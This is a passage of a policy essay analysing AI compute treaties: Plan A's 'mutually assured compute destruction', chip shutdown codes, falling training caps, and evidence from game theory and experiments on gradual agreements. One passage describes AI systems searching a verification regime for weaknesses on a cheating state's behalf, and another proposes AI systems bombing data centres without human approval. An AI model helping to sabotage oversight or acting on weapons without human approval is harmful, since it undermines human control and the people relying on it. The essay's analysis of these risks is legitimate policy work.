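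An example with invented numbers shows how these devices change a state's choice. Suppose making a promised cut is worth 0.5 to a state, and breaking the promise is worth 0.8 if the rival does nothing. If the rival shuts down the state's chips before the state can benefit, breaking the promise is worth only 0.1. Sanctions reduce the state's payoff by 0.2.

| Rival's response | Value of ignoring the cut | Does the state make the cut? |
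|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | No |
| Certain sanctions | 0.60 | No |
| Shutdown with a 50% chance of working in time | 0.45 | Yes |
| Both | 0.25 | Yes |

Sanctions alone would have to impose a loss of more than 0.3 to change the decision. A state that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might ignore sanctions however severe they were, so they are better suited to smaller breaches.

A shutdown alone deters the state if its chance of working in time is above 43%. For it to work, the rival must notice the breach, be able to stop the chips and decide to do so. If the rival has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, the shutdown works 51% of the time, which is enough. If the chance is 70% at each step, the shutdown works only 34% of the time, so the state ignores the cut.

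Using both coded messages and foreign sites makes it more likely that the rival can stop the chips. If the coded messages fail 30% of the time and the foreign sites fail 40% of the time, independently, both fail only 12% of the time. But a second method doesn't help if the rival hasn't noticed the breach or would rather not respond.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A combines the codes and the foreign sites in what it calls mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MACD, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

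Plan A needs this safeguard because it lets hardware keep growing. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence when it accepts the deal in 2029. By 2033 it has far more chips, so it might be only a month away if the deal collapsed. That could happen if one side started a dangerous project and ignored every protest, or stopped letting others see what its data centres were doing. An unrelated war over Taiwan could also end the deal. In each case, Plan A aims to have the new hardware gone before anyone can use it to race to superintelligence.

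The two countries would then fall back on the chips they had kept in cold storage. They would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, since a country with billions of robots could quickly rebuild. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special zones that the rival can easily attack.

In his Forethought article, Davidson works out what would happen if the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. The plan's authors estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. With the growth in compute that Plan A expects, that gives:

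| When the deal fails | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race were 99% likely to kill everybody, making it a hundred times faster could add little to the risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid. Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, so MACD would have a good chance of being tested.

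### Can the rival notice and act in time?

Davidson's first objection is that detection may take days, by which time the explosion could be over. Even if the explosion were only half finished, the cheater could copy its models and methods to a safe place just before losing its data centres, then start the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. He expects a serious cheater to sabotage the verification system first, perhaps by having millions of expert-level AI systems search it for weaknesses. He proposes that all AI models refuse to help with such a search, but admits that inspectors would need similar help to find and fix the same weaknesses.

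Kokotajlo relies on Plan A's research transparency, under which data centres would publish logs of their research as it happened. Rival companies and foreign governments could then raise the alarm much sooner than auditors who visited once a month. That would help against a company that openly tried something reckless, but less against a state that had tampered with the logs.

People may also disagree about what they have seen. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that deterrence in AI is harder than its advocates acknowledge. A critic of Plan A, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it, but an AI breach might go unconfirmed until a panel of experts resolved their disagreements about whether it had happened.

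Davidson's second objection is that destruction may be too slow. The cheater could disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips in advance, disrupt the rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend its data centres. As a partial remedy, he suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own sites abroad.

A third AI power would make this harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to rely on China for the rest. China and Europe could also cheat together.

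### Would the injured side rather race?

Davidson worries most that if one state broke the deal, the other would choose not to respond. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would strike back. The same fear of retaliation would weaken MACD. If the United States broke the deal, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would then lose its own.

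China would also damage its position in the race, because falling back on cold storage would restore the tenfold American lead in chips. Destroying the factories and robots as well could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger opposition to carrying out MACD. In the example above, if the rival had only a 50% chance of choosing to respond, it would need a 93% chance of success at each of the other two steps to deter the cheater.

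He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI systems control of weapons to stop humans losing control of AI. It would also contradict the principle that humans must take part in military decisions, which Bessent said Trump and Xi had accepted in November. Friedman warns that vulnerable data centres could tempt a state to strike first, or to destroy them after a false alarm. If the system were automatic, nobody could question the alarm before it attacked.

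Kokotajlo thinks destroying a rival's compute should do enormous harm to the government that does it, so that no government would do it over a tariff, but only to prevent something worse, such as its own complete loss of power. He accepts that the threat might therefore fail to deter. A new American president might believe that AI companies had made superintelligence safe and let them proceed, while other governments had doubts but were "too chicken" to wreck their economies over a disaster that would probably not happen. Kokotajlo still considers this better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the danger.

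His answer is persuasive if the alternative is no deal, but it amounts to conceding much of Davidson's third objection, because MACD deters only breaches that the rival fears more than an economic catastrophe.

### Disputes short of destruction

The critic mainly complains that Plan A describes in detail how the powers could destroy each other's compute, but hardly explains how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In the plan's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can learn while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

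The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally limit what governments may fight about and give them a procedure for settling the rest, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. The critic doubts that the authors could simply add a procedure later, because Beijing would tend to reject any rule that suited Washington, and neither power would be happy if other countries had the deciding vote.

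Either power could also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres. China might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction for no good reason. The host countries would gain leverage too, which Kokotajlo expects them to welcome. He suggests that Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could own part of the data centres. A sceptic quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China had chosen Canada as a soft target for the United States.

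In comments that Zvi reprints, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers a system in which any of a few powers can stop everyone's compute, including their own, to one in which they can cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. The shared damage would discourage a state from using the threat selfishly, but also from punishing a real breach.

One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt any better system that somebody proposed. Even without one, he argued, open research and MACD would significantly improve on the present situation, with governments settling disputes case by case. The critic answered that the missing structure could stop governments from signing the deal at all. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be making the country's economy vulnerable to its main rival,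 a definite new danger, in order to reduce an uncertain one.

### Enforcing one cut at a time

A falling cap, which neither Davidson nor the critic was discussing, would supply part of the missing structure by defining a breach numerically. Under a cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would be a breach whether or not it frightened anyone, whereas under Plan A a breach is serious only if it frightens a rival enough. The parties could still disagree about the next cap.

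But a state has little reason to destroy an industry over a single missed cut. Suppose the United States kept training at 10^24 FLOP for three months after the cap had fallen to a third of that. China would be unlikely to sacrifice its own data centres over the delay, and American officials would know it. For a breach that is worrying but not terrifying, Kokotajlo expects governments to use ordinary pressure, such as imposing tariffs or not inviting the offender to the next Olympics. A state could therefore miss one cut after another without provoking the destruction of data centres.

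Coded approvals could be more proportionate. China might withhold them from 2% of America's chips for each month of delay and restore them when the United States complied. If the agreement set quotas for total compute, the parties could decide at signing which chips each later cut would affect. The approvals for those chips would expire on the date of the cut, and the chips would stop working unless the rival renewed the approvals. This would largely remove the commitment problem, because the cut would no longer depend on the United States still wanting to make it three years later. China could also stop the chips early, but the United States could then do the same to China's.

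This would help less with a limit on each training run. About 1,600 H100s can complete a run at the opening cap in a week, so switching off most of a country's chips would still leave more than enough for a forbidden run.

A falling cap could also make destroying chips less damaging economically. If both quotas in the earlier example of states with 80 and 8 units of compute were halved twice, the states could use 20 and 2 units and would have 60 and 6 in storage. If the rival could reach only the stored chips, destroying them would do little immediate damage to either economy. The smaller state would still have a tenth as much compute as the larger one, so it would lose less by responding than China would under Plan A. If both states instead had a ceiling of 8 units, the smaller state would have no surplus to lose and could destroy the other's 72 spare units much more freely. The larger state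 would presumably refuse those terms.

Protecting the working chips has a drawback, since a cheater could use them too. The more hardware the parties keep out of each other's reach, the less they lose by carrying out the threat and the less the threat deters cheating.

### Do idle chips keep the danger alive?

A cap slows breakout only if it reduces the hardware a state could use after breaking the agreement. Switching chips off does not do that unless the owner cannot switch them back on. Better algorithms make the remaining chips more dangerous each year. The table shows how long a state would need to train a model that requires 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms available at signing, if the state's chips ran at peak speed and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year.

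| H100s the state could still use | Time at signing | Time after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 months | 4 days |
| 25,000 | 15 months | 17 days |
| 3,700 | Almost 9 years | About 4 months |

The state would have to lose 96% of its chips in three years to keep breakout as slow as it was at signing. If a successful research ban held efficiency growth to 20% a year, breakout with the original 100,000 chips would still take more than two months.

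Sealing the surplus chips gives less protection than destroying them. Inspectors would notice broken seals, but the table suggests that within three years the rival might have only days to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping existing chips may make breakout too quick. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. They rejected this option so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and enforcement would stop rogue states. There is less reason for optimism about stopping the United States or China, since they would do most of the enforcing.

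The draft allows a middle course. Inspectors could verify that unsafe chips were switched off, and chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable in a crisis. If owners wanted to scrap chips, inspectors would supervise and certify the destruction, and nobody could sell the parts without permission. Parties could start with sealed storage and destroy a fixed share each year, which would give a nervous leader time to see whether the rival state was doing the same.

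None of these threats would stop a cheater from using hidden chips, which would be neither in Mongolia nor dependent on a message from Beijing. Plan A expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced, Astral Codex Ten reports. If efficiency tripled each year, after three years the missing 1.5% could do as much work as 40% of the world's chips could at signing. Under Plan A, according to Kokotajlo, the lawful projects could adjust their pace to stay ahead of a secret one. A falling cap would hold them back while the secret project improved.

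## Is a series of reductions easier to agree than one low cap?

A series of small cuts would probably be easier to sign than one low cap, because each government would give up little at the first cut. It would be harder to complete, because the parties would have to agree again, or at least comply again, every time the cap fell. Companies would also keep any powerful models they had trained while the cap was high. With one low cap, governments would face most of the sacrifices and the political fight at the beginning.

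Suppose the United States and China want to limit new models to the capability that 10^24 FLOP of training can produce at signing. They could impose that cap at once, much as Hughes proposed to end the battleship race in 1921. Or they could start at 10^27 FLOP, which would allow nearly every existing model, and reduce the permitted capability tenfold each year for three years. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall thirtyfold each year, reaching 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years.

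### What a small first step buys

A president could sign the 10^27 cap without idling many chips. Inspectors could start with the easiest sites to find, since only very large clusters could reach that cap within months. Before setting deeper cuts, the parties would also learn how fast algorithms were improving, which is now very uncertain.

Governments have sometimes reached an agreement in stages after failing to reach it in one step. The United States first sought a treaty that would immediately make other countries ban foreign bribery as strictly as it did, but failed to get one. Governments then split the goal into stages, which led to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997.

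Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* offers one explanation of why partners who distrust each other begin this way. It models two partners who each know their own intentions but not the other's. They choose together how much to put at stake, then decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. The best arrangements generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Bad partners soon reveal themselves, and two good ones can build cooperation however pessimistic they were at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) found that starting small is also the only arrangement of its kind that passes a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate it.

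An example with invented numbers shows the attraction of starting with a small reduction. China thinks there is an even chance that the United States will cheat. Over ten years, China gains 10 from a full agreement if the United States is honest and loses 15 if it cheats. Joining at full stakes is therefore worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, so China refuses. If the first year carries only a tenth of the stakes, China's gain from an honest partner falls slightly, to 9.1, while its loss to a cheat falls to 1.5. The agreement is now worth 4.55 − 0.75 = 3.8, so China signs.

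A series of reductions works only if a government that intends to cheat China does so in the first year. A government that could gain 1 by cheating now or 10 by cheating next year would wait, so the stakes must rise slowly enough that it gains nothing by waiting. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, countries usually agree to arms treaties in phases because a huge, quick deal would be disastrous for a country that complied while the other cheated.

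Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous every year, so the stakes rise under a falling cap whether or not the parties want them to. A state that plans to cheat later therefore has good reason to keep every early promise, and its early compliance would be weak evidence of what it would do once a small cluster was enough to train a dangerous model.

### When a step cannot be taken back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, give a different reason for moving in stages. In their model, two players can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Disarmament is one of their examples, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Normally a player can punish cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation, but a state that has destroyed some of its weapons can only refuse to destroy more. Each side must therefore always have some cooperation left to withhold,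 which rules out full disarmament in one step.

Their formulas can be applied to two states that each have 100 units of surplus chips. Destroying a unit costs its owner 1 and brings each state extra safety worth 0.6. If both destroy everything, each gains 20. But a state that kept its chips while its rival destroyed 100 units would gain 60, and the rival could not get its chips back. If both value next year's gains at 90% of this year's, this is the fastest schedule that neither has a reason to break:

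| Year | Units each state destroys | Total destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 19 | 45 |
| 3 | 14 | 59 |
| 4 | 11 | 70 |
| 5 | 8 | 78 |

Both theories have the partners proceed in steps, but Lockwood and Thomas put the largest cut first, while Watson starts with the smallest. The order differs because Watson's partners are trying to discover each other's intentions, which the partners in Lockwood and Thomas's theory already know. Lockwood and Thomas's schedule also needs patient governments. If the two governments valued next year's gains at less than two-thirds of this year's, neither would destroy anything.

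The argument applies to destroying chips or revealing secrets to inspectors, but much less to the cap itself. If China broke a training cap, the United States could resume large training runs. Lockwood and Thomas found that even slight reversibility lets sufficiently patient players cooperate fully from the start, though for a given level of patience, slight reversibility may not be enough. So the parties might adopt a low cap on the first day, seal the surplus chips, and destroy them over several years.

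### Small and large stakes in a Beijing laboratory

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested gradual steps on 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University. In each round, every member of a four-person group received 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

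The players could not talk to each other and did not know what later stakes would be. After each round they learned only whether all four had contributed. The experimenters compared three paths to the same high stake, with 18 groups on each:

| Path | Stake in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Groups that all contributed in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% |
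| Gradual | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 61.1% |

In two of the 18 sessions, the high stake was 12 instead of 14. The gap between the gradual path and the others is large, although the 61.1% represents only 11 groups. The experimenters then shuffled the players into new groups. Players from the gradual path were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute, but became less willing when their new partners did not contribute.

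The middle path is closest to the sequence suggested in the MIRI draft, where three stages without a cap are followed directly by the ban above 10^24 FLOP. On the evidence from Beijing, years of easy cooperation might prepare states less well for that jump than a series of rising demands would.

Cooperation was easier in this game than in an AI race, partly because players couldn't free-ride: anyone who refused to contribute gained nothing from the others' contributions. The game therefore resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which a state wants to hold back if its rival does. Ye and colleagues contrast it with an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, in which players could gain by free-riding. Starting small worked best there too, but few people cooperated once the stakes were high.

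A player whose partners failed to contribute lost at most 14 points and received another 20 in the next round, whereas a state whose rival secretly built superintelligence might not get another chance. The players also learned immediately and for certain whether everyone had contributed. Inspectors could not promise to establish compliance as quickly or with as much certainty.

Delay hardly hurt the players, but it would hurt the parties to a compute agreement a great deal. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it would improve 1.7-fold before the parties reached full stakes in six monthly steps, and 729-fold if the steps were yearly.

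Rewards may work differently from demands. Ye and colleagues describe another experiment, by Offerman and van der Veen, that used a subsidy to try to revive cooperation after it had failed. A large subsidy worked better when introduced suddenly than when raised in stages. A compute agreement could apply both results by tightening its limits in stages but giving members their full access to chips or models on the day they join.

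### Who would come to want the next cut?

Early cuts can also change what companies and governments want. Lockwood and Thomas mention research on the international trade talks that lowered tariffs over decades. When the first cuts move workers out of a protected industry, some of them lose their specialized skills. The country would then gain less from restoring the tariff, so it can safely promise a deeper cut. Irreversibility does not explain the slow pace, because a government can always raise a tariff again.

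Climate policy researchers call a similar process sequencing. Subsidies for wind and solar power made clean electricity cheaper and created firms that benefited from strict limits on coal. The European Union's carbon market, which also uses a falling cap, began in 2005 with plentiful, mostly free permits. From 2013 the cap fell each year by 1.74% of a fixed baseline. Governments increased the yearly cut to 2.2% starting in 2021 and to 4.3% starting in 2024.

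Introducing a cap in stages can also strengthen its opponents. Power companies made windfall profits from the free permits, and heavy industry fought to keep the free permits it received. The European Union also has courts that can enforce the cap on its members, but the United States and China would have no such court to enforce a cap between them.

A compute cap would create some supporters. Companies that sold inspection equipment would want it to last, and the owner of the best existing model would welcome a limit that stopped competitors from matching it. If cloud companies replaced their training clusters with chips suited only to running models, their governments would gain less by leaving the agreement. But data-centre builders would gain from a slower schedule, and under a high initial cap they would keep building. Europe's sequence took almost twenty years to reach a yearly cut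 of 4.3%, while a compute cap might have to fall by 67% a year just to hold AI capability constant.

### The case for stopping early

A low cap has to be ratified only once. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a government that won that vote once might not win it again after the next election. In the earlier illustration, where each of two powers has a 90% chance of accepting a cut, the chance that both accept three cuts in a row is 53%. A single low cap would be the better choice if its chance of adoption were higher than that, though a series that failed might still have achieved one or two cuts.

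The other argument for an early stop is that nobody knows where the danger begins. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake now. A schedule that allows runs of 10^27 FLOP in its first year is safe only if the danger begins above that level.

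If the first cap is high enough to let someone train a dangerous model, later cuts cannot undo that. Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them. That would require much more intrusive inspections. More chips would also spread around the world while governments waited to make deeper cuts. Scher and colleagues think large secret state data centres probably do not exist yet, but expect that to change as governments realise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

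The obvious objection to one low cap is that governments would be asking the AI industry to accept most of its losses on the first day. That industry is far bigger than the CFC industry was when governments banned CFCs. Scher compares the CFC market at that time, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, which exaggerates the gap because it sets a market's size against a company's worth. Scher's own rough guess is that AI is about 30 times larger.

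The line would also be less clear than it looks. In August 2025, Scher described a draft that required monitoring above eight H100-equivalents. The version published in November set the limit at 16. Neither number marks a known boundary between safe and dangerous AI. A low training cap would also have to be corrected as algorithms improved.

### Loosening a limit or undoing growth

In his article for Forethought, Davidson would begin by pausing hardware growth, following the usual advice to prefer the more reversible option when a choice is uncertain. Governments could start building again later, but would struggle to destroy what they had already built. Governments do not yet know whether they could detect a breach and destroy the offender's data centres in time, whether they could eliminate covert projects, or whether developers could make software that is useless to a thief with few chips,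 but they will learn more about each.

The same reasoning favours starting with a low training cap. The parties can raise a cap of 10^24 next year if it proves too strict, but they cannot untrain a model, and someone may have copied it. They would also get support more easily for raising a cap than for lowering one, because owners of idle chips would favour an increase.

Raising the cap would still need the rival's consent, and a state that preferred the limit could refuse. The limit would also delay medical or scientific advances that better models would have made possible, and some people would die in the meantime. If a constant-capability cap had fallen for five years while efficiency tripled annually, returning it to its original level would raise permitted capability 243-fold at once. Such a sudden increase could be dangerous, so the parties would have to raise the cap in steps, just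 as they lowered it.

### Plan A, Plan S and pacing at home

Plan A would allow much more hardware than a low cap. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a cautious decade in which the economy roughly doubles every year and the process stays reversible. That reversibility depends on the mutual threats to destroy data centres, whereas under a low cap most of the dangerous hardware would never be built or switched on.

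The AI Futures Project also sketches a full shutdown, Plan S. According to Zvi, the group is sympathetic to it but does not recommend it, because the agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. Under Plan A, AI development would instead continue and the public would share the gains, so voters would have something to lose if the deal collapsed. The plan also uses the time to study better models, because the deal may not last.

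Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He thinks this gradual plan's main value is that it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. Governments would then have to recognise the warning and stop after years of growing rich from AI, and Davidson expects them to resist that kind of reversal.

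A shutdown would leave less hardware for a later race, especially if governments also dismantled the chip industry. But one of the plan's defenders pointed out in a discussion that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more under Plan S. Lawful projects would have stopped, so the secret one could overtake them after a few years of algorithmic progress.

Another possible first step needs no treaty. In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for help to pace AI development, Lifland and colleagues proposed that the United States begin with its own companies. They offer four options, starting with the simplest:

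- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their best models, for instance by devoting all their compute to serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** At least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research that companies publish, leaving 5% for everything else.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
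- **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors would judge whether a company kept the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month.

The plan would move through its steps in order, using only one of the middle two, and become international as early as possible. The first step is the strictest, and later ones allow more progress. The plan resembles a low cap that the government then refines, although the ceiling on risk could be very loose. A company that stayed at a 1% risk each month would run an 11% risk over a year.

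Domestic pacing would take less diplomatic effort than a treaty and let officials practise measuring compute. But a president could end it as easily as start it, so it would do little to assure China that it would last. It would also use up the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined the pause but nobody enforced it elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

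### Mixing the two

The parties could start with a low cap and make small corrections, or start with a high cap and make cuts that need no new agreement. The table applies five designs to the example above. The last column assumes that the process stops permanently after the first yearly cut, except under the unchanged cap, which has no cuts.

| Design | First cost | Later decisions in three years | Largest permitted run in year three, in FLOP at signing-year efficiency |
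|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 10^27 and negotiate each cut | Small | Three large ones | 9 × 10^26 |
| Start at 10^27 with every cut fixed at signature | Small | None, unless a party wants a change | 9 × 10^26 |
| Start at 10^27 with cuts that happen unless both powers postpone them | Small | None, unless both want a delay | 9 × 10^26 |
| One cap of 10^24, never changed | Very large | None | 2.7 × 10^25 |
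| Start at 10^24 with a yearly correction to a third | Very large | Three small ones | 9 × 10^24 |

If the parties stop halfway, the damage, measured in permitted compute, is a hundred times greater when the cap starts high than when it starts low and gets corrections. Even if they made two of the three large cuts before stopping, the limit in year three would be equivalent to 3 × 10^25, slightly looser than a cap of 10^24 left unchanged since signing.

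The three designs that start with a high cap differ in what could stop the cuts. Either government can stop negotiated cuts by refusing consent, but it can avoid a fixed schedule only by leaving or breaking the agreement. Automatic cuts can be postponed if both governments agree, which lets them delay a mistaken cut but also lets them put off a needed one under pressure from their own companies.

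Starting with a low cap and making small corrections is the safest option, and the corrections could also be automatic. Each would only offset better algorithms, so a government would have less reason to fight it. The difficulty is getting governments to sign at the start. Those not frightened enough to accept a cap of 10^24 might still accept 10^27 with a fixed schedule of reductions. They could reduce the risk of the higher starting cap by making the first deep cut within months, before companies could finish many runs near it.
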